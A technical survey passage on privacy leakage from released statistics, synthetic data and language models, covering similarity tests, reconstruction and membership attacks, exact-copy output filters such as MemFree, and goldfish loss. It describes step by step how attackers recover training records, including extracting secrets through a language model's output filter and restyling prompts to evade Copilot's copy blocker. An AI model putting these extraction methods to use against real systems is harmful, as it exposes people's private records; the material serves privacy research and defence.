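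Supporters of the order cite accuracy and trust. The order calls accurate and objective information a primary goal, and the Bureau reports concerns that noise made its statistics less accurate and less trustworthy. North Carolina's budget office notes that the order gives no reason for the change, but that Bureau officials have said publicly that advanced techniques are hard to explain and so erode trust (North Carolina OSBM, 2026). The blocks under water and the children without adults lend these concerns some support. But the older data also contained errors, which users couldn't see. Ballesteros and colleagues found that swapping, like the differential privacy system used in 2020, can cause large errors in rural areas, and that the two methods biased a type of analysis common in voting rights cases in opposite directions.

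Opponents of the order expect less useful statistics, weaker protection or both. *An American privacy emergency* (Dwork, 2026), a statement co-signed by other computer scientists, says the order takes the Bureau back to techniques from the early 1970s. *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026), from APDU, an association of data users, argues that modern methods often give more accurate results than rounding and notes that even critics of the 2020 system are worried. It also reports that the order has delayed the survey's one-year data indefinitely. Georgetown CCF's *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) objects that the order took effect immediately, without public comment, and overrode the agencies' technical experts.

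The attack on the 2010 tables bears directly on this dispute because those tables were already a form of coarsening. They failed to protect people because there were so many of them and they were so detailed. Coarser tables would protect people better. If the Bureau rounded every count to the nearest five, 12 of the Alabama block's 13 occupied combinations of sex and age group would show zero, including the one that contains the only man aged 67 to 69. The tables would then show very little about the people who live there. How much an attacker could still learn from many overlapping tables of this kind depends on how coarse the Bureau makes them. Nobody can measure that for the 2030 Census yet, because the Bureau plans to release its first demonstration data in mid-2027.

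## Synthetic tables that pass tests for copied records

An organization can release synthetic data instead of tables of real counts. It fits a statistical model, called a generator, to the real records and publishes artificial records drawn from the model. A bad generator may reproduce the records it learned from, so sellers of synthetic data check for copies and near-copies, and many treat a data set with few of them as safe. In statistical disclosure control, this is the closest parallel to judging a language model by how rarely it repeats its training text.

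### What the tests compare

Ganev and De Cristofaro (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics*, examined the public claims of twelve synthetic data companies. Nearly all said their products complied with privacy laws. Five offered no differential privacy and relied on similarity checks. According to *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026), the European Commission used such checks on synthetic records of cancer patients.

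The tester needs the training records and an equally large set of other real records that come from the same population but were not used to train the generator. There are three common tests.

- The identical match share is the proportion of synthetic records that exactly match a training record. The data pass if it is no higher than the proportion of held-out records that do.
- The distance to closest record (DCR) is how far a synthetic record lies from the nearest training record. If the columns hold categories, the distance is the number of columns in which two records differ. The tester takes the fifth percentile of these distances, and the data pass if it is at least as large as for the held-out records.
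- The nearest neighbour distance ratio divides the distance to the nearest training record by the distance to the second nearest. It is low when a synthetic record lies unusually close to one particular person. The tester again compares fifth percentiles.

The held-out records show how much similarity to expect by chance, since two people can have the same entries in every column. For this reason, *An Energy-Driven Framework for Privacy-Aware Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) notes that exact matches don't prove memorization. It also notes that a synthetic table with no exact matches may still not be private.

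### A table with no copied rows

Suppose a clinic trains a generator on five patients and releases five synthetic ones.

| | Born in | Age | Job | Illness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Iceland | 60s | baker | epilepsy |
| Real | France | 30s | baker | asthma |
| Real | France | 40s | driver | asthma |
| Real | France | 50s | nurse | diabetes |
| Real | France | 40s | teacher | diabetes |
| Synthetic | Iceland | 40s | nurse | epilepsy |
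| Synthetic | Iceland | 30s | driver | epilepsy |
| Synthetic | France | 50s | teacher | asthma |
| Synthetic | France | 60s | driver | diabetes |
| Synthetic | France | 60s | nurse | asthma |

No synthetic record matches a real one, and each differs from its nearest real record in two of the four columns. Suppose the held-out patients include a French nurse in her fifties with asthma. She differs from the real nurse only in her illness and from the next closest patients in two columns, so her distance is 1 and her ratio is 0.5. The synthetic records all have a distance of 2 and a ratio of at least 0.67. With so few records, the fifth percentile is practically the lowest value, so the synthetic data pass all three tests.

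Suppose an outsider knows an Icelander who goes to this clinic. Both synthetic Icelanders have epilepsy and nobody else does, so the outsider can guess the diagnosis. Without the Icelander's record, neither "Iceland" nor "epilepsy" would have been in the training data and the generator could not have produced them, so the synthetic data leak the diagnosis by the leave-one-out comparison. The generator changed the patient's age and job, which the outsider doesn't need, but kept the link between birthplace and illness. The distance tests count all four columns equally.

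Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025) found a similar real case in *The DCR Delusion*. In Adult, a widely used sample of 1994 US census data with 48,842 records, only one person's country of birth is "Holland-Netherlands". They trained many copies of CTGAN, a neural-network generator, some with this person's record and some without it. The value appeared in 92% of the synthetic data sets when the record was included in training, and in none when it was left out. All the synthetic data sets passed all three tests. The synthetic records containing the value were not the ones closest to the real person's record.

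### How often data that pass still leak

Yao and colleagues tested three generators on three data sets. In seven of the nine combinations, every synthetic data set passed the tests for copied records. They then ran membership inference attacks that use only the released data, not the test scores. The attacker knows the target's full record and the type of generator, and has similar records from other people. For each target, the attacker trains 1,000 generators, half of them with the target's record, and fits a classifier to learn how the record changes the output.

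For one combination, the Adult data set with a generator called BayNet, the researchers attacked all 1,000 people in the training set. Every synthetic data set passed the tests for copied records, yet the attack had an AUC of at least 0.6 for 200 people, including 54 for whom it was at least 0.8. For the other 800, it did little or no better than guessing.

In another of the nine combinations, where BayNet learned from UK census records, 12% of the synthetic data sets failed at least one test. If the tests tracked leakage, removing these data sets should have made the attack less successful, but its AUC stayed just as high. This result covers only one generator and one source of data, but it is the study's most direct evidence on whether selecting for less similarity protects anyone.

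The tests do no better on diffusion models, newer generators that start from random noise and refine it into records step by step. All the data sets that Yao and colleagues made with two such models passed the distance test. For most of these data sets, an attack using only the synthetic data identified more than 5% of the training records with no false positives. *On Privacy in Data-Space Tabular Diffusion Models* (2026) also rejects distance measures as a stand-alone test. In several of its experiments, changing the training settings or the amount of synthetic data changed how well membership inference worked, while some of the similarity scores stayed the same.

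### When the test itself leaks

Ganev and De Cristofaro showed that synthetic data can easily pass these tests while exposing sensitive records. A synthetic data set that repeats the held-out records passes all three, because its distances are the same ones used for comparison, yet it reveals half of the sensitive data. A data set with almost exact copies of every outlier (a person with an unusual record) also passes if it repeats one common record often enough that the fifth percentile of the distances falls among the repetitions.

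Ganev and De Cristofaro's main attacks exploit the scores that companies show customers as proof that a data set is private. The software has to use the real records to calculate these scores. The researchers assumed an attacker who has no real data and doesn't know how the generator works, but can draw as much data as they like from one trained generator, add rows of their own, and read the scores whenever the data pass the tests.

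To find out whether someone was in the training data, the attacker requests the scores with and without the person's record added to the synthetic data. If adding the record raises the number of exact matches, say from ten to eleven, the record was in the training data. To infer an unknown attribute of someone in the training data, the attacker tries each possible value and sees which one produces the extra match. For one outlier in a reduced version of the Adult dataset, membership inference by this method had an AUC of 1 against all five generators tested and took less than a second. Three earlier attacks that used only synthetic data had AUCs between 0.51 and 0.66, except for 0.95 against one generator and 0.80 against another.

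Their more ambitious attack, ReconSyn, recovers whole records of people the attacker has never heard of. It works in three steps.

1. The attacker draws a large synthetic sample and looks for small, isolated clusters, which is where outliers are likely to be.
2. The attacker submits each candidate row from these clusters together with, say, 100 copies of a common row whose distance is already known. If the software reports an average distance, simple arithmetic gives the distance of the candidate. A distance of zero means that the row is a real record.
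3. For candidates that are only close, the attacker changes one column at a time. If the distance grows, the old value was right. If it doesn't, the attacker tries other values for that column until the distance reaches zero.

The table shows the share of outliers recovered after the second step and, where the attacker continued, after the third. For MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, Ganev and De Cristofaro also counted images with one wrong pixel.

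| Generator | Reduced Adult | Adult | Census | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrivBayes | 100% | 44%, then 95% | 54%, then 98% | 0%, then 99% |
| MST | 100% | 5%, then 90% | 84%, then 99% | 0%, then 97% |
| DPGAN | 96% | 2%, then 78% | 15%, then 82% | 0%, then 97% |
| PATE-GAN | 100% | 2%, then 81% | 37%, then 83% | 0%, then 97% |
| CTGAN | 99% | 0%, then 80% | 74%, then 90% | 0%, then 80% |

These figures are weak evidence of what the synthetic data leak without the scores. Ganev and De Cristofaro also ran the attack on artificial points drawn from the true distribution without using the training records, and it still recovered 95% of the outliers. It recovered all 192 outliers in the reduced Adult data even when the generator picked every column's value at random. Training the generators with differential privacy, at an epsilon of 0.1 or 1, did not help either, because the scores still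 came from the real records without any noise. When the attacker had only one synthetic data set and one set of scores, the attack found 8% to 17% of the outliers in the reduced Adult data, with most of its guesses wrong, and none in the other data sets.

An organization that publishes one data set and keeps the scores to itself is therefore largely safe from this attack. Ganev and De Cristofaro object that customers could no longer verify the seller's claims, and that limiting the number of queries would undercut the promise of unlimited data. Those are problems for the seller's business, but they don't make the remedy less effective. The attack does refute the claim that any data set that passes the tests can be shared safely along with its scores.

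Some companies delete every synthetic record that lies too close to a real one, but this filtering can itself leak information. In an example with only two columns, Ganev and De Cristofaro applied such a filter to 100,000 data sets drawn from a source that had no access to the training records. The plotted points covered the whole area except for small holes, and each hole in the sparse regions had a real outlier at its center. The filter had therefore revealed people about whom the unfiltered data contained no information. Finding records this way doesn't work on data with many columns unless the attacker is looking for a particular record.

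### Real records where lines cross

Some generators leak whole records through the synthetic data alone. SMOTE, a method common in healthcare, picks a real record and one of its nearest neighbours and places a synthetic record at a random point on the line between them. Suppose a patient is 40 years old with a blood pressure of 120. SMOTE might produce the points (42, 122), (45, 125) and (48, 128) on the way to one neighbour, and (41, 125), (42, 130) and (43, 135) on the way to another. None of these points matches the patient's record, but each set of three lies on a straight line, and the two lines cross at the patient's real values, (40, 120).

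In data with many columns, two lines hardly ever meet by accident, so a crossing is strong evidence of a real record. *Neighborhood Watch* (Lautraite, Allard and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier attack of this kind recovered 85% of the targeted records on average across eight data sets, with no false ones. In those tests, SMOTE had used each real record several times, which makes lines easier to find. Lautraite and colleagues adapted the attack to the harder case where each record is a starting point only once. They tested it on Avatar, a commercial method, set to blend only two neighbours, as in two published releases of data on multiple sclerosis patients. The attack reconstructed a significant part of a breast cancer data set with 449 records.

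Lautraite and colleagues also compared attacks with one of the distance measures that Avatar's developers proposed as evidence of privacy. This measure is the share of people whose closest synthetic record is not the one made from them. For 2,139 patients with HIV, it was 87% when Avatar was set to blend ten neighbours. Matching each synthetic record to the closest patient linked only 4% of the records to the right person. When they instead ran Avatar 200 times to learn where each patient's synthetic record tends to land, they linked 29%. This attack requires all the original records, so the result is a benchmark and not a realistic threat, but it shows how much a measure based only on which record is closest can underestimate the share of records that can be linked.

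### Inferring a secret from accurate statistics

A generator can also leak information when it does not interpolate between records or reproduce rare values. Synthetic data is useful because statistics calculated from it are close to the real ones, and the attack in *A Linear Reconstruction Approach for Attribute Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data* (Annamalai, Gadotti and Rocher, 2023) exploits this closeness. The method resembles reconstructing census records from published tables, except that its equations are only approximately true.

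The attacker has the synthetic data and every column of the real data except one, which holds a yes-or-no secret. Suppose Ann and Beth are the only widowed nurses in the real data, and Beth and Cara the only nurses over 80. In the synthetic data, 52% of widowed nurses have the secret attribute, and so do 96% of nurses over 80. Multiplying each share by the two real people in the group gives

$$a + b \approx 1.04 \qquad b + c \approx 1.92$$

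where $a$, $b$ and $c$ stand for Ann's, Beth's and Cara's secrets and must lie between 0 and 1. The second equation requires both $b$ and $c$ to be close to 1, which leaves almost nothing for $a$. Beth and Cara have the attribute and Ann doesn't. The attack writes down thousands of such equations, uses a linear program to find the values that fit them with the smallest total error, and rounds the target's value to 0 or 1.

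To rule out population-level inference, the researchers picked a target whose other attributes were unique in the data and replaced the target's secret with a coin flip before training the generator. The coin flip is unrelated to the person's age or job, so an attacker who doesn't see the synthetic data is right 50% of the time, and any accuracy above that must come from the target's own record. The researchers repeated this 500 times for each generator, with 1,000 real records each time.

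The attack worked best against RAP, a generator that adjusts artificial records until their statistics match the real ones. Each target had a unique combination of known attributes but was not otherwise selected for being unusual. With a million synthetic records, the attack guessed the secret correctly 87.4% of the time on US survey data and 94.8% on records of fire department calls. With 1,000 records, accuracy fell to about 72% and 73%, and with 100, to about 55% on both. Each additional record makes the statistics more precise, so a company that tests a small sample but releases a large one will underestimate the leak.

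The attack was much less accurate against other generators. Its accuracy against CTGAN stayed close to 50% however many records the researchers released, as it did against a generator that draws each column independently. Ganev and De Cristofaro cite earlier attribute inference attacks with AUCs of at most 0.75 against PrivBayes and about 0.5 against MST and CTGAN. But CTGAN's statistics were always off by more than 20% on average, and no generator without differential privacy had both an average error below 20% and an attack accuracy below 60%. CTGAN also exposed the Dutch person in the Adult data, so an attack's failure on a random target doesn't prove that everyone is safe.

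Another limitation is that the attacker must know everyone's other attributes, which few outsiders do, although Annamalai and colleagues point out that agencies sometimes publish ordinary records and synthetic data from the same survey. The study compared attacks and did not separate data sets that passed the pass-or-fail tests from those that failed, so its evidence concerns leakage from synthetic data in general.

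A differentially private version of RAP reduced the leak considerably. At an epsilon of 10, the attack's accuracy on the survey data fell by 38 percentage points, to about the level of a coin flip, even though the formal guarantee at that epsilon is very weak.

### What to measure instead

In *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data*, Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues (2025) asked thirteen privacy experts to rate recommendations over three anonymous rounds. The panel included critics of the census attack, such as Muralidhar and Francis. It agreed that nobody should report similarity scores on their own as a measure of privacy, and recommended measuring membership and attribute disclosure. It also agreed that epsilon is not an adequate substitute for these measurements unless it is close to zero, so differentially private data need them too.

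For attribute disclosure, the panel wants testers to compare how well an attacker can predict the attributes of people in the training data and of people outside it. Only the difference counts as disclosure, and the panel would call it unacceptably high only if the attacker's accuracy is also high in absolute terms. This rule could miss large leaks about rare conditions. If including someone's record raises an attacker's estimate of their chance of having a disease from 1% to 30%, the leak is large, but a guess that the person has the disease would still probably be wrong.

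The panel also recommends calculating the risk for every record rather than only for a preselected group of outliers. The results of Yao and colleagues support this, because their own method for identifying vulnerable people missed many of them.

Requiring a match on every column can hide a leak, just as requiring an exact match can when testing a language model. Pilgram and colleagues took ten health data sets with 20 columns each and simulated an attacker who looks for synthetic records that match a target. They tried matching on every possible combination of columns. The attack was much less successful with all 20 columns than with the best smaller combination, because a single wrong value prevents a match.

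They also warn about a common misreading of membership inference. Testers often say that membership in a data set of people with HIV reveals a diagnosis, but they draw all their candidates from people with HIV, whose diagnosis the attacker would already know. Lautraite and colleagues did this with their HIV data. In an example based on Ottawa, 1,000 of the 2,172 young people with HIV are in the training data, so guessing that a randomly chosen one of them is in it would be right 46% of the time. Among all 322,835 young people in the city, the same guess would be right 0.3% of the time. An attack that looks precise in the first group can produce mostly false positives in the second.

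Papers from 2026 test privacy in different ways. *TabSCM* (2026) presents a new generator as privacy-preserving and uses distance to the closest record as its privacy measure. *SNPgen* (2026), which produces synthetic genetic data, combines exact matches and distances with a membership inference test. But that test also relies on distances to the synthetic data, so it could miss a clue like the Dutch birthplace.

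The choice of baseline matters as much as the choice of attack. *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (Francis and Wagner, 2025) gives the example of an attack that infers the sex of construction workers with 98% accuracy, which is no better than always guessing "male" if 98% of them are men. Earlier methods set the baseline by removing the target from the data, anonymizing the rest again and repeating the same attack. The paper proposes instead training the best available prediction model on the original data without the target. This gives a higher baseline because the model is trained on undistorted data, and the tester doesn't have to repeat the anonymization.

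Francis also lets the attacker abstain, because many attacks succeed only on a few people but can tell which guesses are likely to be right. He combines precision $P$, the share of guesses that are correct, with recall $R$, here the share of people about whom the attacker makes a guess:

$$\text{score} = P \left(1 - \left(\frac{\log_{10} R}{\log_{10} 0.0001}\right)^{3}\right)$$

The final measure is the attack's gain over the baseline as a fraction of the largest possible gain, (attack − baseline) / (1 − baseline). Suppose the baseline scores 0.60, and an attacker who has to guess about all 1,000 people is right 65% of the time. The measure is 0.125, well below the 0.5 that Francis considers safe. But if the attacker is right about 95 of the 100 people they are most confident about, the attack scores 0.94 and the measure is 0.84, which he counts as a serious loss of anonymity.

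To compare the methods, Francis ran 8,883 attacks on nine data sets in which he had swapped 20% of the values in each column between records. The earlier approach rated about a quarter of the attacks as safe that the new one flagged, though only about 1% of all attacks were both serious by the new measure and missed by the earlier one. With 80% of the values swapped, both approaches found every attack safe. Francis calls the earlier ratings wrong, but he judges them only against his own measure, and the weight it gives to recall is a judgement. The baseline can also be too high if the data contain relatives or joint account holders with nearly identical records, because the model can then learn about the target from them.

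## A filter that blocks every exact copy

The tests on synthetic data look for copies in a finished product. Developers of language models can apply a stricter check by screening every token during generation to block all exact copies. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, describe such a filter and show that models using it still output training text in slightly altered form. This was the first clear demonstration for language models that blocking exact copies is not enough to prevent leakage.

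### How the filter works

A crude filter waits for the model to finish, then rejects the output if it matches a passage in the training data. If the model gives a memorized passage nearly all the probability, retries keep producing that passage and the user gets nothing. The filter also misses output that starts with copied text and then diverges from it.

Ippolito and colleagues instead used 10-grams, which are sequences of 10 consecutive tokens. Before adding a token to the output, their program checks whether it would complete a 10-gram from the training data. If so, the program sets that token's probability to zero and chooses the most probable token that passes the check. They called this method MemFree decoding.

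Their training data was the Pile, a public collection of 825 gigabytes of text, which is too large to search at every step. They therefore stored its 10-grams in a Bloom filter, a long row of bits that all start at 0. To store a 10-gram, the program uses seven formulas that each turn it into a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To look up a 10-gram, it calculates the seven positions again. If any of the bits is 0, the program never stored that 10-gram. If all seven are 1, it probably did, although other entries may have set the same bits by coincidence. A Bloom filter therefore never misses a stored sequence but sometimes blocks a harmless one. For a false positive rate $f$, the number of bits it needs per stored sequence is

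$$\frac{-\ln f}{(\ln 2)^2}$$

At a false-positive rate of 1%, the filter needs fewer than 10 bits per stored sequence, however long the sequence is. A filter holding every 10-gram in the Pile would take 40.5 gigabytes. Models mostly memorize repeated text, so Ippolito and colleagues stored only the 10-grams that occur at least ten times, which took 1.6 gigabytes.

The program never lets the model complete a 10-gram that the filter holds. Any copied stretch of ten or more tokens contains a 10-gram from the training data, so a filter that holds all of those 10-grams reduces exact copying of that length to zero, however much the model has memorized. The largest model in the study copied more than 12,000 passages without the filter and four with it. Those four occur fewer than ten times in the Pile, so the filter did not contain them.

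The guarantee doesn't cover strings shorter than ten tokens. "The patient tested positive for HIV in March" has eight words, so if each is one token, the filter can block it only when the text just before it is also part of the match. The same is true of most phone numbers. Longer passages can also get through with small changes. Suppose a model has memorized the next 50 tokens of a passage perfectly, and the filter forces it to replace the first one. If the model returns to the passage after each replacement, it produces nine correct tokens before the filter forces another, so 45 of the 50 tokens are right.

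### How much near-copying remained

To count near-copies, Ippolito and colleagues used BLEU, a score from machine translation. It measures what share of the output's single words also occur in the true text, does the same for its runs of two, three and four words, and averages the four shares. They counted any output that scored above 0.75 as a near-copy, a threshold they set high on purpose. If every token is a word and no word repeats, the output with 45 of 50 tokens right scores 0.76 and barely counts. They also saw clear memorization in some outputs that scored below the threshold.

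The experiments used four GPT-Neo models, with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, and passages from the Pile. Each model received the first 50 tokens of a passage and generated the next 50 by greedy decoding. Without the filter, larger models came much closer to the true text. With it, the average BLEU score stayed at about 0.6 at every model size. The filter therefore reduced near-copying as well as exact copying, most of all for text that the Pile repeats often. But much of the original wording remained, and some outputs, many of them lists of numbers, were still close matches in which the filter had changed only a few tokens. In 0.16% of cases, the filter raised the similarity score by more than 0.1 because the replacement token led the model back to the original text. The filter worked slightly less well on Pythia, a newer family of models trained on the same data.

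Near-copies are hard to count with any fixed rule. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* set a limit of five edits and found clearly memorized outputs that exceeded it only because of differences in punctuation and formatting.

Later tests on larger or newer models produced similar results. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement*, trained Llama 3.1 8B further on *New York Times* articles and then had it continue them. MemFree cut the longest passage that any output shared with the real continuation from 542 characters to 73. Yet the number of edits needed to turn an output into the real text rose only slightly, because MemFree left most of the text unchanged.

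*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase et al., 2026) tested MemFree on Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 4 Scout, using 16 copyrighted novels. The goal was to close three quarters of the gap in copying between each model and one trained only on openly licensed text. MemFree met this goal in one of six comparisons, and only with a large loss of factual accuracy and fluency. But the blocklist for each prompt held a single retrieved passage instead of the whole training set, so a complete filter might do better.

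Zhang and colleagues also asked their model questions about facts in the articles, and scored the answers by how many words they shared with the correct ones. The score was 47.9% without a filter and 45.0% with MemFree. With their own method, BloomScrub, it was 47.8%, nearly the same as without a filter. BloomScrub finds copied passages with a Bloom filter and has a second model rewrite them. It can also refuse to answer if long quotations remain after several attempts. With that option on, no output contained a quotation of more than 50 characters.

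This result is a success for copyright, because the law protects wording and not facts. It would have been alarming if the articles had been medical records. But it does not measure information leakage, because Zhang and colleagues did not compare the answers with those of a model that was not trained on the articles.

### Restyled requests

People can also get around an exact-match filter by changing the style of the prompt. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, had an option to block suggestions that match public code. Ippolito and colleagues switched it on and gave Copilot the opening of well-known public code with superficial changes, such as variable names in another language. Copilot continued in the new style and reproduced the rest of the algorithm in a form that no longer matched the stored version. Even when given unaltered text that is common in the Pile, Copilot sometimes changed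 the capitalization, spacing or spelling enough to avoid a match.

The researchers ran a similar test on GPT-3 and PaLM, two general language models. The later of two GPT-3 versions produced near-copies of 30 of 42 open-source licences when prompted with their original openings, 25 when the openings were all in lower case and 13 when they were all in capitals. Neither model had a filter, so the test shows that they could restyle memorized text but doesn't measure how often a filter would have missed it. A developer could convert everything to lower case before checking, but the possible styles are unlimited, and Ippolito and colleagues expected the problem to grow as models improve.

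### What a refusal reveals

A filter can also create a new leak. Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, point out that what the filter blocks depends directly on the training data. Any 10-gram the model outputs is not in the filter, but the filter probably contains a 10-gram if the model would almost certainly have output it and didn't.

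Suppose a clinic's filter blocks the sentence "Maria Lopez of 14 Mill Lane has been in treatment for epilepsy since 2019", and the model has learned nothing from it. The system can still output the sentence with asthma, diabetes or any other illness, but not with epilepsy. If Lopez's record had been absent, the system could have output the epilepsy version too, so the filter leaks her diagnosis by the leave-one-out comparison. The filters that left gaps around real people's records in synthetic data leaked information in the same way.

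Debenedetti and colleagues showed that a filter can leak data the model behind it never memorized. They added 1,000 secret cryptographic keys to a filter but did not train the GPT-Neo models behind it on them. They recovered about 90% of the keys from the filter's behaviour alone, although this took roughly 340,000 queries on average, which the operator of a real service might notice. They also estimated from the public code Copilot blocked that GitHub had last collected training data in October 2021.

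Only text stored in the filter can leak this way. Ippolito and colleagues' filter left out anything that occurs fewer than ten times in the Pile, so its refusals reveal nothing about a record that appears once, but it also doesn't stop the model from copying that record. If the developer stores every 10-gram instead, the filter blocks exact copies of the record, but its refusals can reveal it.

### Why the data-processing inequality does not apply

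It may seem that filtering a model's output could never make leakage worse. Information theory has a theorem to this effect, the data-processing inequality. Let $X$ be the training data, $Y$ the model's output and $Z$ what the user sees after filtering. If the filter computes $Z$ from $Y$ alone, with or without random noise, then

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the average number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. A filter that removes everything shaped like a phone number meets this condition, provided that its designer wrote the rule without looking at the training data. Its output can't reveal more about the data than the unfiltered output would.

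MemFree computes $Z$ from both $Y$ and $X$, so the theorem doesn't cover it. For example, a model that always outputs the same sentence, whatever its training data, reveals nothing about that data, so $I(X;Y) = 0$. If there is an even chance that the sentence is in the training data, and the filter blocks it when it is, the user learns whether the sentence is there, so $I(X;Z)$ is one bit.

Even where the inequality holds, it means only that filtering can't add information. A filter that just rewords a diagnosis may not remove any.

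Differential privacy has a similar rule. Any further processing of a differentially private output keeps the guarantee, as long as it doesn't use the data again. MemFree does use the data again, so Debenedetti and colleagues conclude that training the model with differential privacy doesn't protect against leaks through the filter. The definition of differential privacy shows why. Let $D_1$ be a data set that contains a certain record, $D_2$ the same data set without it, and $S$ the set of outputs that include the record's text. With $D_1$, the filter makes the probability of $S$ zero. With $D_2$, it is some positive number $p$, however small. The guarantee would require

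$$p \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot 0$$

and no value of epsilon satisfies that.

### Merits, costs and filters in use

The filter's main advantage is that it needs no retraining. A developer can add it to a finished model and update it with new texts whenever someone complains, while methods that change the model's weights require more training. Vijayavallabh (2026), in *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?*, says retraining a model for every takedown request is impractical. The filter is also fast. In the tests by Ippolito and colleagues, 10,000 lookups took about 50 milliseconds, and He and colleagues measured almost no slowdown. For users who aren't trying to extract text, the filter reliably prevents long exact copies that they might otherwise publish by accident.

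The filter also blocks some text that nobody needs to protect. Ippolito and colleagues checked the reference answers for several standard benchmarks against their filter. They found that 89% of the reference summaries for US congressional bills contained at least one blocked 10-gram, such as part of the name of a well-known law. Russian was worse affected because GPT-Neo's tokenizer splits Russian words into many tokens, so ten tokens may be only a few words. These figures are a worst case, since a good summary doesn't have to match the reference.

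The filter doesn't change the model, so it offers no protection once someone has the weights. They can run the model without the filter, and a membership inference attack that uses token probabilities works as before.

Companies still used filters of this kind in 2026, mostly to protect copyright. GitHub added the blocking option to Copilot in June 2022, according to its *Preview* (2022). GitHub says Copilot now compares each suggestion and the code around it, about 150 characters in all, with an index of every public repository on the site. Depending on the user's settings, it discards matching suggestions or shows them with a link to the source. Fewer than 1% of suggestions typically match. Some Copilot products can't block matches and only show references. GitHub promised to indemnify business customers who use the filter, and later extended the promise to those who use references. Since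 the index contains only public code, blocking a suggestion usually reveals little. But GitHub refreshes the index only every few months, so it may still contain code that the owner has deleted.

Microsoft sells a service that scans the output of any language model for protected material. It flags more than 11 words of a song's lyrics, and more than 200 characters of a news article even if the wording is only "substantially similar". It checks code against an index that ends in April 2023. Google Cloud lists "recitation" among the reasons its models may stop generating, and defines it as output flagged for "unauthorized citations". Microsoft's thresholds suit lyrics and articles, but a sentence that reveals a named person's diagnosis is usually much shorter than 200 characters, so it would pass even if it were copied word for word from a newspaper.

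## Goldfish loss: leaving tokens out of training

A developer can try to stop a model from learning whole passages, rather than filter its output. *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!* (Hans, Wen and colleagues, 2024) proposed preventing such memorization with the goldfish loss, which leaves some tokens out of the quantity that training minimizes.

### How the loss and the mask work

In ordinary training, the loss on a passage is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens that really come next:

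$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log P(x_i \mid x_{<i};\theta)$$

Here $L$ is the number of tokens in the passage, $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $x_i$ is the token at position $i$, and $x_{<i}$ is the sequence of tokens before it. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss. If the passage appears often enough in training, the model assigns almost every token a probability close to 1 and can reproduce the text verbatim.

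The goldfish loss adds a mask $G_i$, which is 0 for the tokens left out and 1 for all others:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{goldfish}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i=1}^{L} G_i \log P(x_i \mid x_{<i};\theta)$$

$|G|$ is the number of tokens that count toward the loss, and about one token in $k$ is left out. Hans and colleagues mostly used $k = 4$. The model still uses the masked tokens as context for predicting later ones, but training never corrects its predictions of the masked tokens. When the model later generates the passage, it has to predict these tokens from general patterns of language, and a wrong prediction usually makes the output diverge from the original text.

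The web contains many copies of the same text, so the mask has to hide the same tokens in every copy. A mask drawn at random for each copy would fail, because with $k = 4$ the chance that a given token is masked in all of ten copies is about one in a million. Masking every fourth position would also fail, because a news article starts at a different position on each site that carries it.

Hans and colleagues therefore used a hash function, which turns the preceding $h$ tokens into a number between 0 and 1. The number looks random, but the same tokens always produce the same number. They mask the next token if the number is below $1/k$. A small $h$ would keep the model from learning some common phrases. With $h = 7$, for instance, it might never learn to finish "the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power". They chose $h = 13$, because sequences of that length are rare enough that there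 is little reason for a model to memorize them.

### Long passages and short facts

Hans and colleagues illustrate the effect with a calculation. Suppose a model has memorized a text so well that it gives each token a probability of 0.999. It then reproduces 256 tokens exactly in 77.4% of attempts. Now suppose the developer used the goldfish loss with $k = 3$. The model still gives two thirds of the tokens a probability of 0.999, but it guesses the masked third correctly only 95% of the time. The chance of reproducing $n$ tokens exactly is

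$$0.999^{2n/3} \cdot 0.95^{n/3}$$

With goldfish loss, the chance of reproducing a 256-token passage exactly is only 1.06%. For 16 tokens, however, the chance falls only from 98.4% to 75.3%. A shorter passage gives the model fewer opportunities to make a mistake, and a name with a diagnosis can easily fit into 16 tokens.

The figure of 95% suits ordinary prose, where the next word is often easy to guess from context. The digits of an identity number are much harder to guess. If a number has nine digits and each is one token, $k = 3$ masks three of them on average. The model would then output the right number about once in 1,000 attempts. This offers some protection, but a thief who can check candidates would have only 1,000 to try instead of a billion. For about 3% of such numbers, the mask would cover none of the digits.

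A single-token diagnosis has a two-in-three chance of counting in the loss, in which case the model learns it as in ordinary training. If the record mentions the illness three times, each time after different words, the chance that all three mentions are masked is 1 in 27. Even then, the record may list medicines that reveal the illness.

### How much copying remained

In their harshest test, Hans and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model for 100 passes over 100 Wikipedia articles. It memorized 84 of the articles word for word with the ordinary loss, and none with the goldfish loss at $k = 4$. But the longest in-order sequences that the goldfish-trained model shared with the articles were still about twice as long as those of a model that had never been trained on them.

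In a second test, closer to normal training, Hans and colleagues trained 1.1-billion-parameter models from scratch on 20 billion tokens, mostly web text, that included 2,000 Wikipedia passages repeated 50 times each. At $k = 3$ and $k = 4$, the ROUGE-L scores mostly overlapped with those of a control model that had never seen the passages. At $k = 4$, 81% of the outputs that diverged from the original text first diverged at a masked token, which is good evidence that masking caused the divergence.

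The method requires some extra computation. At $k = 4$, a developer has to train on 26.7 billion tokens for 20 billion to count toward the loss. With the extra tokens, the models predicted new text about as well as ordinary ones. Their benchmark results were similar even without the extra tokens.

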